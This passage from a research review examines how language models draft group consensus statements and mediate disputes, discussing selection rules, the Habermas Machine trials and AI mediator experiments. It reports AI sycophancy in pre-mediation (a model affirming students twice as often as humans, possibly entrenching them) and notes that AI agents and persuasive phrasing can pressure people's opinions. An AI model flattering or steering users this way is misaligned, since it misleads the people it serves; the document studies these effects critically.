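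In a group of five choosing among ten equally likely drafts, one member is 20% of the group, so she can block a draft if she prefers more than 80% of the drafts to it. She can therefore block her last choice, even if the other four members all rank it first. For two voters, according to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), the core contains the options that both rank in the top half, except any that could be replaced by an option that is better for one voter and no worse for the other. Two communities could use this two-voter version of the rule if each could agree on its own ranking, which is a large assumption.

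The protection also depends on which drafts the language model tends to write, and it is limited when nearly all of them share the same omission. Suppose that only 5% of its drafts about Ayodhya mention the demolition, and that half the group prefers all of these to all the others. Those members could block the drafts they like least, but not every draft that omits the demolition, because blocking a draft requires them to prefer more than half of the pool to it. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the pool broadly acceptable, but a mediator would need a way to check that they do.

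*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a different way to protect the least satisfied member. Its algorithms estimate how well a text suits each member and search for a text that makes the lowest of these estimates as high as possible. The estimates are based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model instructed to express that member's opinion. A text can be likely according to both sides' models and still leave out what they disagree about.

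### Bridging between groups

Bridging-based ranking favours statements that win approval across groups which usually disagree. Its simplest form, max-min agreement, scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. A group of 20 people therefore has as much influence as a group of 80, which matters when one side sends fewer participants. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used this method in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*.

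Someone has to decide which groups to compare. Comparing only two nations can hide a split between religious and secular people within each, while comparing dozens of subgroups lets one small subgroup block a statement. The percentages are also partly predictions, because participants in a large dialogue can vote on only a few of the statements and software estimates the rest of their votes.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, finds the dividing line from the votes themselves. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and the system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original model, from when the network was still Twitter. With agreement votes in place of helpfulness ratings, coded as +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree", it predicts person p's vote on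 statement s as:

μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ × fₛ

- μ, the overall intercept, is the general tendency of voters to agree with statements.
- iₚ, the voter's intercept, is how much more readily person p agrees than other people do.
- iₛ, the statement's intercept, is how much agreement statement s attracts whichever side the voter is on.
- fₚ and fₛ are the positions of the voter and the statement on the axis that best explains who disagrees with whom. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

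The system fits all these numbers to the votes and ranks statements by iₛ. Suppose that 80 Hindus and 20 Muslims vote, that their positions on the axis are +1 and −1, and that μ and every iₚ are zero. All the Hindus agree with the first statement and all the Muslims reject it, so its average vote is 0.6. In each community, 60% agree with the second statement and the rest reject it, so its average is 0.2. The first statement has fₛ = 1 and iₛ = 0, because the axis accounts for all its support. The second has fₛ = 0 and iₛ = 0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower average.

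This corrects for unequal group sizes without anyone labeling the voters. It works less well for people who dissent within their own group. If the main axis separates Hindus from Muslims, a single number per voter cannot also represent a disagreement between men and women in both communities. A later version of the model can use several axes, though a division that involves few voters may still be too weak to affect them.

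Konya and colleagues combined the two approaches. They kept any statement that either passed a threshold for max-min agreement or had both a high intercept and a position near the middle of the axis. The second test could keep a statement that bridged the main divide but seemed unpopular in one small demographic group, perhaps only because a prediction was wrong.

### Why the vaguer text wins

One statement about a disputed holy site might be "We should respect all holy sites." Another might be an access plan under which each community enters by its own gate at fixed hours and a joint committee hears complaints within a week.

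| Statement | Agreement in community A | Agreement in community B | Max-min agreement | Statement's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Respect all holy sites" | 96% | 94% | 94% | 0.90 |
| Access plan | 70% | 62% | 62% | 0.32 |

Both methods select the general statement. (The intercepts again assume μ and every iₚ are zero and the communities' positions are +1 and −1.) Both worked as intended, since people do agree more with the general statement. They can agree with it while meaning different things by "respect", and it doesn't require anyone to open a gate.

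Concrete terms tend to lose support because each one gives somebody a reason to object. If each additional clause put off a tenth of the people who still agreed, four clauses would reduce approval to about 66%. Real clauses can also attract support, and some participants will reject a platitude because it is empty. But the more people a statement has to satisfy, the more likely it is that someone will object to any given detail. This is a plausible cause of the bland statements that the Habermas Machine's developers worry about in large groups.

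One remedy is to set a minimum level of concreteness, such as requiring every statement to specify at least two of three things: who will act, what they will do, and when. The access plan would then win because it specifies all three, while the general statement would be excluded for specifying none.

Max-min agreement then falls from 94% to 62%, and 38% of community B disagree with the chosen text. The percentage does not measure how strongly they object, and some may regard separate gates as surrender. A precise timetable for cleaning the courtyard would also meet the concreteness requirement, although it has nothing to do with the conflict. A statement that the communities disagree about who owns the site would fail, unless the designers made an exception for records of disagreement. Whoever defines concreteness therefore shapes the settlement, so the parties should approve the definition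 before they see any drafts. Even with these problems, the requirement is better than a rule under which the statement that says least is most likely to be chosen.

A designer could instead ask for different drafts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a new prompt could make the Habermas Machine highlight areas of disagreement. But the prompt changes only the language model's drafts, which would still have to win the vote.

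### Returning several statements

A system can represent a group with several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) present a method that produces a slate of statements, each expressing a complete point of view, and prove a guarantee about whom the slate represents.

Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements, each assigned to 20 of them. The slate fails if a group of at least 20 people would all rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below that level. Fish and colleagues call the absence of such a group balanced justified representation. To achieve it, their algorithm looks for the statement and group of 20 people for which the lowest rating in the group is highest. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among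 the remaining 80.

They had considered giving people credit for partial agreement with several statements, but found that this would produce vague and inoffensive slates. Suppose a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person has one statement that expresses her view exactly, which she rates 3 and the other person rates 0. Both people rate two milder statements 2. Adding up each person's ratings favours the two milder statements, because 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0. Matching each person to a single statement favours the two exact ones, because 3 is more than 2. A small change in how representation is defined therefore determines whether the slate preserves the disagreement or obscures it.

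The guarantee covers only groups of at least 20 people, and a group of 20 has no valid complaint if one member is satisfied, even if the other 19 dislike the statements that represent them. The proof also assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. In tests on opinions about abortion, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-level scale, and it correctly ordered 86.7% of pairs of unequal ratings.

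Fish and colleagues used the method to turn 100 Americans' opinions on abortion into five statements, which they tested on 100 other people. The researchers matched each participant to a statement to make the ratings as high as possible, and 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from the same opinions, the figure was 78. Much of the benefit may therefore come from allowing five statements instead of one, with the algorithm adding a little more.

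A slate can also mislead readers about how common each view is. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), gives the example of a slate that gives equal space to two opposing opinions when far more people hold one than the other. In an opinion survey, giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it solves this. In a conflict between two nations, proportional space may look like a victory for the larger one. With 80 people from one side and 20 from the other, a slate of five would have four statements from the first side and one from the second. A mediator might reasonably give each side equal space and print the number of people who hold each view beside the statements.

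### Mapping opinion groups

On Polis, an online consultation platform, participants write short statements themselves and vote on one another's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into opinion groups. As Wojcik and colleagues explain, it then promotes statements that win agreement across the groups. It also shows where the groups disagree.

The map depends on what people submit. If nobody submits a statement about who owns the site, the map cannot show that people disagree about it. The map may also understate a disagreement that matters more than all the others, because each vote counts equally, whatever its subject. Two people who vote the same way on 19 practical statements and differ only on ownership have 95% of their votes in common, and might well end up in the same group.

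### The flattening each rule invites

| What the system favours | Flattening it invites | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| High average approval | Pricing | Small gains for most members outweigh one member's sacred value |
| Wins in ranked votes | Omission | A majority prefers a draft without the minority's main grievance |
| Approval from the least satisfied member or group | Vague wording, omission | Any clause that one side dislikes lowers the score |
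| A high statement intercept in the Community Notes model | Vague wording, omission | Claims that divide the camps score poorly, and smaller divisions within them may not register |
| A representative slate | Omission | Groups too small to earn a statement disappear |
| Agreement across Polis groups | Vague wording, omission | General statements rise, and a sacred issue counts as one vote among many |

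None of these rules directly rewards a statement for weakening people's convictions. But people rate a statement after reading it, so one that persuades them will score higher than an equally accurate one that does not. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore score persuasive phrasing higher, even though no designer intended it.

Analysis cannot establish how often these tendencies affect real groups. Bakker and colleagues ran an experiment in which people rated statements that the system had chosen by the average, by the product and by the least satisfied member. The choice of formula made no reliable difference in the expected direction. The only clear result was in the opposite direction, with statements chosen by the average doing better for the least satisfied member than statements chosen to please that member.

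One possible reason is that drafts resembling P were rare. In the main evaluation, about half the questions did not divide the group at all, and every formula is likely to pick a similar draft for people who already agree. Prediction errors may also have hurt the least-satisfied rule, because it relies on a single predicted score while the average uses all of them. Bakker and colleagues suggest that drafts with a high average also tended to please the strongest dissenters. These explanations fit British policy questions better than Ayodhya, where it is easy to imagine a draft that delights four people and is unbearable to the fifth.

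Leaving people's opinions out of the drafting had a clearer effect. Members whose opinions the system silently ignored rated the resulting statements about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than the others did, but rated the quality of the writing about the same.

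## Experiments in which AI writes a group's common statement

The largest test of AI-written group statements is the series of trials that introduced the Habermas Machine. In 2023, Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, some to supply training data and others to take part in seven experiments. A typical session lasted about an hour and covered three policy questions, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. Participants knew that an algorithm produced the group statements. The researchers registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance.

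### The comparison with human mediators

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. In every round, the other members read one statement by the mediator and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for its greater length (126 words on average, compared with 105 for the mediator's).

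A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the competition was weak. The human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional experience, though they had instructions and could earn a bonus. They also wrote only a first draft, because this experiment had no critique phase. A professional would normally ask people what they meant and what they could accept before drafting. The result shows that people slightly prefer the machine's first draft to an amateur's.

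A separate panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The abstract calls the statements "more informative, clear, and unbiased", but the evidence for "unbiased" is only that they seemed less likely to express the writer's opinion. The raters saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, which would matter most to a party to a conflict.

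The critiques improved the statements. Across three main cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into the critiques, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them only some of the time. Groups ranked the revised statements higher when the machine had received the critiques.

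### How far people moved

Immediately before and after the session, participants rated their agreement with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers used these ratings to calculate an index of group agreement, the gap between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60.

The index rose by six to nine points on average in the three main cohorts. One person changing sides can move the index of a five-person group by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every four to seven groups. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This comparison covers only rounds in which all five members were present at both ratings, so it would miss a group that lost a dissatisfied member.

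The index counts which side people are on and ignores how strongly they feel. A move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" has a large effect on it, but a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" has none. It would therefore not change if a worshipper's certainty weakened to a mild preference. Participants rated how important each question was, before and after, but the main article does not report how those ratings changed. Importance is also different from sacredness, since a person can think the minimum wage is extremely important and still be happy to bargain over it.

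About 77% of rounds began with a disagreement. People moved more often towards the initial majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, than towards the minority, which grew in 20% to 26%.

### Why they moved

To check whether people converge simply from learning what others think, Tessler and colleagues had another 372 participants read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statement. Agreement in those groups did not change. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) found that people in two large online deliberative polls converged after answering the same survey twice, even without any discussion. Tessler and colleagues' comparison helps with this problem, because if answering twice explained the Habermas Machine's results, the participants who only read opinions should have converged too.

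But the two sets of groups differed in other ways. The participants who only read opinions wrote no critiques, so they spent less effort on each question. They also never saw a text described as the group's view. People may move towards such a text because its reasoning is good or because they do not want to disagree with the group, and the index cannot be used to tell which.

AI may not be essential to the effect either. In an exploratory analysis, people converged to a similar extent in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. Ordinary discussion can also bring people closer. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the gap between a group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.37 points after discussion alone, and by 0.56 points when members had first reflected on the issue with an AI's guidance.

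Goyal and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of people's ratings changes. Suppose five people rate a claim 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. If they finish at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, their ratings are closer together but in the same order. If they finish at 5, 2, 4, 3 and 6, the spread is the same as in the first case, but the first person has moved above three others. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it, is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

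Deliberation reshuffled people more than answering the survey twice did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Goyal and colleagues think reshuffling may be a sign that people reconsidered, whereas a uniform drift looks more like conformity. Careless answers also reshuffle people, so the measure needs a comparison group. DeepMind has published its data, so other researchers could apply the same test to the Habermas Machine.

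### What participants reported, and whether they felt pressure

After each round, participants said whether their views had changed. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of cases, not changing in 60%, and moving in some other way in about 5%. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement 67% of the time and their own original opinion 33% of the time.

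Together, these figures mean that in at least 27% of cases a person reported no change of view and still chose the group's text over their own. That may be harmless, because the AI can often express a view better than a person can in five minutes. But some people may not have noticed that the group's text had left out one of their points. Asking participants what was missing from it would help to separate the two explanations.

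The main article gives no figure for how many participants felt pressure to agree. The procedure removes some sources of pressure, since nobody has to object in front of the others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that this makes people more willing to share their true feelings. Other sources remain, because a member who dislikes the winning draft knows that it won a vote, and people may defer to a system they believe is objective, as Cohen and Kugelberg warned in a letter to *Science*.

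Some related evidence suggests that AI systems can create social pressure. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), in *From Divergence to Consensus*, summarise the result as showing that groups of agents can steer opinions by increasing social pressure. A single statement written on behalf of five people is different, but it could have a similar effect on the one who disagrees.

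In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants moved sliders to record both their opinion and their confidence after each exchange with three AI agents. This measure would also suit trials of group statements, because it would show when someone kept her opinion but became less sure of it. The index of group agreement would not show that change.

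### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether the statements favoured the majority. They used embeddings, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each question, they drew a line between a plain "no" ("We should not raise taxes") and a plain "yes", and placed every opinion and group statement along it. A minority weight of 0.29 means roughly that the statement lies 29% of the way from the majority's opinions to the minority's.

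Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques it rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share of the group, probably because the first statement pleased the majority and so most of the objections came from the minority. These weights are good evidence that the system did not write only for the larger side. By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports lower scores for minority opinions when ordinary models summarise a thousand opinions.

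However, the measure shows only how far a text leans towards yes or no, and it is imprecise, since the position of people's opinions on the line accounted for about 41% of the variation in their ratings. A statement can land near the middle by setting out both sides' demands or by saying that both sides have good points. In the Ayodhya dispute, a sentence expressing general sympathy for Muslims might move a draft as far along the line as a sentence about the demolition of the mosque, although only the second would state the grievance.

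After the critiques, the statements leaned towards the minority's view, but participants more often changed their own views towards the majority's. A mediator who checked only the text for omissions would miss this change in participants' views.

### A representative sample, and the question of Brexit

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen by the Sortition Foundation, which runs citizens' assemblies, to match the UK population. They took part in three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. Every group considered the same nine questions, without the expert testimony normally given at a citizens' assembly. Endorsement was about as high as before, and group agreement rose again.

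| Position | Before | After | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% agree | 51% agree | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | Marginal |
| Reach net zero | 75% agree | 80% agree | Marginal |
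| Free childcare from birth | 33% disagree | 41% disagree | Not significant |
| Brexit | – | No change | – |

These comparisons were exploratory, and with nine questions an occasional marginal result could be due to chance. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that a slant in the machine's statements explained the shifts, although the estimate pointed in that direction (p = 0.15).

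Brexit is probably the closest of these questions to an identity-based conflict, because many British people came to define themselves by the side they took. It was also the question on which nobody changed position. Support for encouraging national pride, which also concerns identity, rose by 15 points, but agreeing to encourage pride does not require anyone to give up a claim. According to the GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a public talk, Tessler said that the shifts were small and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

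A mediator need not regard the Brexit result as a failure, because the groups may have produced an accurate account of their disagreement. They may instead have endorsed a few sentences that avoided the subject, and someone would have to read the statements to find out which.

It is also unknown whether the other shifts lasted, because the trials did not include a later survey. The 15-point rise in support for reducing the prison population, for example, could have disappeared within a week.

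### Whether vague statements did better

Some selection rules seem likely to favour vague wording. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on statements from the Habermas Machine trials. The researchers, who include one of the machine's lead developers, expected ambiguity to help.

Dong and colleagues define a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. For "We should respect all holy sites", a case might be a community that closes a shrine to outsiders during its festival. If a share x of raters think the text allows the closure, the score for that case is 4x(1 − x). The score is 0 when all raters give the same answer, 0.36 when they split 90 to 10, and 1 when they split evenly. The text's ambiguity is the average score across all cases. They used one language model to write the cases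 and another to act as the raters.

They looked at eight questions, with about 70 statements each, and included only groups that had at least one supporter and one opponent at the start. The more ambiguous a statement was, the fewer people strongly agreed with it and the more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity apparently weakened supporters' agreement without persuading opponents. Dong and colleagues also examined four consultations on Polis, in Taiwan and Austria, and found that ambiguous statements did not consistently bridge the opinion groups.

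This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simple prediction that the vaguest text wins, at least for policy questions. In a test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' scores had only a moderate correlation (0.48) with those of real people, and Dong and colleagues did not repeat the check on the Habermas Machine's statements. The cause is also uncertain, because a deeply divided group might both lead the machine to write vaguely and be hard to please.

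The selection rule also matters, because a rule that counts everyone who agrees, however slightly, would penalise a vague statement much less than one that rewards strong agreement. The result could also differ in an identity-based conflict, where a precise clause may cross somebody's red line.

### Measuring consensus by the similarity of texts

Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles measured consensus without asking people how much they agreed. Thirty computing students at a Greek university held 75 online sessions in pairs, discussing questions such as whether patients with healthy lifestyles should have priority in health care. In each session, one of three language models proposed a common position. If either student rejected it, the model asked why and tried again, for example by clarifying a term or suggesting a compromise.

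The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each student's first opinion and the proposal the pair accepted. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. ChatGPT averaged 0.70, Jamba 0.61 and Mistral 0.58, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT was the best facilitator.

A simplified example shows why this measure cannot distinguish agreement from vague wording. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which represent a text's subject, the side it takes and any new practical terms. A Hindu litigant's opinion is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a Muslim litigant's is (0.8, −0.6, 0). The two opinions address the same subject but take opposite sides.

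| Draft | Embedding | Similarity to the Hindu opinion | Similarity to the Muslim opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This site matters deeply to our town" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A detailed plan for shared access | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The Hindu litigant's own position | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The empty sentence has the highest average because it contains only what the two opinions share. The access plan scores lower because it adds practical terms that neither litigant had mentioned, even if both would welcome them. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and are less tidy, but they also place texts on the same subject close together.

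The score is also hard to interpret in the other direction, because a student who accepted a proposal far from her first opinion may have learned something or given in. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles acknowledge that the measure may miss the quality of an agreement. The students' decisions to accept or reject each proposal are better evidence, but the study had no pairs who talked unaided, so it is unclear how much the models contributed. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a safer design, in which researchers compared texts and also asked the human members whether they agreed with the group's final description.

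### From policy questions to identity-based conflicts

The trials support using AI to draft a group's common statement and revise it after criticism. AI can probably do this on other subjects too, because the task depends on reading several opinions and putting them into words. The evidence that groups become less divided is much less likely to apply to other subjects.

The developers screened out questions that might provoke offensive replies, which would have excluded questions about many identity-based conflicts. The participants were paid volunteers. Unlike a delegate from Ayodhya, they had no community to answer to, and the statements they endorsed had no consequences.

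The minorities in the trials were also temporary. Someone who was outnumbered on the voting age could be in the majority on taxes twenty minutes later. In a conflict between two communities of unequal size, the same people may be outnumbered on every question, so a slight drift towards the majority in each round would add up. The extra weight that minorities received after the critiques might offset some of this, but the trials were too short to show whether it would.

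Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy, which people have little chance to build if they never interact. They add that a policy can fail in practice if its supporters do not trust one another. They leave open whether a good text can last without that trust.

Few trials have come closer to such conflicts. Fish and colleagues studied abortion, a deep moral disagreement, but gave each person one of five statements to suit their views, so opponents never had to endorse the same text. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) describes an experiment that paired people from opposing sides of a conflict. Each pair built an illustrated story with the help of a human or automated mediator, and the researchers measured anger towards the other group and willingness to compromise. These outcomes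 are more suitable than approval of a text, but two people can tell a story together without settling any of the claims that divide their communities.

Researchers could design a trial for identity-based conflicts by combining measures they already use, though none of these trials combined them all. They could ask participants beforehand whether any benefit would make them give way, record participants' confidence along with their opinions, and ask each side whether the statement expressed its claim. They could then repeat all the questions a month later.

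## Experiments in which AI intervenes in a dispute or conversation

In most disputes the parties talk to each other, and a mediator has to decide when to step in and whether to soften a message or propose terms. The group-statement trials didn't test this, because their participants never spoke to one another. Researchers have tested AI systems in these roles in other experiments, but mostly on disputes that matter far less to the parties than the Ayodhya dispute does to those involved.

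### Rewording messages

The mildest kind of help changes only how people word their arguments. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), 1,574 Americans chatted online with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which at every other turn offered three rewordings of the message that person had just written. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit it or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

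The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents and hear them out, or about 6 points more willing when their partner had received all four planned suggestions. Positions on gun laws changed no more than in unassisted chats. The benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

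This is a good result for a mediator, because the conversation improved without anyone having to concede anything. But the rewording may have changed more than the tone. Argyle and colleagues confirmed that the new messages stayed on the same topics, but the messages also contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. "I will never give up my rifle" and "I would find it hard to give up my rifle" are about the same topic, but a partner who reads only the second could misjudge how firm the refusal is. That hardly matters between strangers in a survey, but a negotiator might base an offer on the mistake.

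*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a test on the platform adhocracy+ in which AI recommended comments for people to read. Participation rose, and users had a higher opinion of the discussion without feeling less autonomous. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) extended the use of message suggestions to live group chats about politics, with 711 participants.

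Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had Americans talk about immigration with a chatbot that spoke for the opposing party. Afterwards, participants were six percentage points more likely than a control group to choose a conversation with a real member of that party. This could be useful before a mediation, since persuading people to meet is often much of the difficulty. But it may not work equally well for both sides. In an experiment with 605 people, *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot increased empathy among the American participants but not among the Latin American participants.

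In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) aimed instead to change what people thought. Walter instructed a chatbot to move each participant towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale on topics such as American support for Ukraine. The chatbot reduced polarisation, and the effect lasted a month. Paid human persuaders and a fixed text did about as well. Anyone who thinks radical moral disagreements lack a principled middle has reason to hesitate before calling this a success, because the chatbot's target was the midpoint regardless of which side had the better reasons.

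### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a mediator that could also suggest terms. They asked 164 people to play the seller in an online dispute. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a negative review of the other. They must settle four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who apologises. Each participant first divided 100 points among the issues by importance, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a deal that met those priorities.

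An AI mediated some of the disputes, and untrained people recruited online mediated others. After every message, a smaller OpenAI model rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and a larger model wrote an intervention if the score was above 7. The human mediators had the same instructions as the AI. Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each party had given to each issue.

| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
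|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended with someone walking away | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after an intervention | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Openings at which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in impasse rates were not statistically significant (p = 0.53). With so few disputes, the results are compatible with an AI mediator lowering the walkaway rate by about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or raising it by about 11.

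The finding on emotion is firmer, though it depends on a weak measure. Tempers often cool by themselves after a heated moment, so Hale and Gratch had the smaller model mark where it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes. Sellers did not calm down significantly at those points. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions by dividing each message among anger, fear, sadness and other categories. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Anger is therefore the only negative emotion that the model measured reasonably well, and the difference in anger by itself between the three conditions was marginal (p = 0.07).

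Hale and Gratch also asked whether the mediators helped people find deals that were better for both sides. Such deals exist when the parties care about different things. The buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review up. A seller might put 20 points on avoiding a refund and 60 on getting that review removed. If the buyer took down the review in return for a full refund, the buyer would gain 57 points and lose 14, while the seller would gain 60 and lose 20. A seller with the average weights, about 39 for the refund and 30 for the review, would lose nearly nine points overall from the same swap.

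The researchers measured this potential as one minus the cosine similarity between the two parties' lists of points. It is about 0.08 for the average weights and 0.44 for the imaginary seller, if she splits her remaining 20 points evenly. Where the potential was high, disputants with an AI mediator tended to jointly score more points than those with a human one, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was clearer in the sellers' own scores (p = 0.04) than in the buyers' (p = 0.16).

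GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, which the sellers learned only afterwards, so a seller with an AI mediator was talking to two language models. A deal needs both parties' consent, so the results on impasse and joint gains partly reflect how readily GPT-4o accepts a proposal. The sellers' calmer messages may also have been a response to a calmer GPT-4o. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people, or to comparisons with trained mediators.

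The mediators also knew the parties' priorities from a table of points, which most mediators don't have. Real parties tend to hide their priorities because an opponent who knows them can exploit them. The AI may have been better mainly at using the table, and a professional who had to learn the parties' priorities by asking would have a harder job.

### Trade-offs and sacred values

Trade-offs work in the jersey dispute because every issue can be exchanged for some amount of the others. Someone who holds an issue sacred rejects any such exchange. A Muslim litigant at Ayodhya could put all 100 points on the mosque, but the points would not show that she would refuse to trade it.

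In a dispute over a jersey, one of the AI's suggestions was that the buyer post a short apology while the seller took down a review and gave 20% store credit. That is a sensible trade between a buyer and a seller, but between two communities it would mean paying for an apology. An AI that proposes trade-offs at 38% of its openings could repeatedly trigger the backfire effect found in the peace-deal surveys within a single session.

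This inference combines two separate lines of research and could be wrong. The mediators were instructed to look for agreements that benefited both sides, and a model might be more careful about a holy site than about sportswear. However, Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may lean towards evaluative mediation. The AI here proposed terms even though it was prompted to be neutral and seek a voluntary agreement.

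No published experiment appears to have had an AI mediate between people who hold the disputed value sacred. Chen's thesis, *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, comes closest in subject. It examines whether generative AI can respect "sacred" values while handling "mundane" interests, but it relies on simulated scenarios. Konya and colleagues worked with people from both sides of a violent conflict, but their case study had no comparison group.

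*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) offers some indirect support for the worry. Its 336 participants discussed American defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but framed them in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. When the framing clashed with a participant's own values, the conversation backfired. This suggests that a mediator can provoke resistance merely by framing a dispute in moral terms that clash with a party's values. The mechanism may differ from the one in the peace-deal surveys, though, because nobody offered these participants money or asked them to give anything up.

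An experiment could test the inference directly. Researchers would first find out which participants hold the disputed issue sacred, then randomly assign everyone to a mediator that proposes trade-offs or to one that only asks questions and restates what participants say. If the inference is right, the mediator that proposes trade-offs should do worse than the other with participants who hold the issue sacred and better with the rest.

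### Preparing one party

Mediators often talk to each party alone before a joint session, to learn what that party wants and help it prepare. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) automated this stage, called pre-mediation. Thirty-eight students imagined they were about to negotiate chores, quiet hours and guests with two roommates. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes preparing with an AI system, and the other 18 prepared with a professional mediator.

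Both groups trusted the mediator more afterward and were more confident that everyone would benefit from the outcome. The AI estimated students' preferences and attitudes better than the human mediators did. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

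The issues also became more important to students who had talked to the AI, by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and less important to those who had talked to a person, by an average of 0.36 points. Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as entrenchment and the decrease as flexibility. Groups this small can easily differ by chance. Still, if two delegations each prepare with an assistant that keeps telling them how reasonable they are, they could plausibly arrive further apart than if they hadn't prepared at all.

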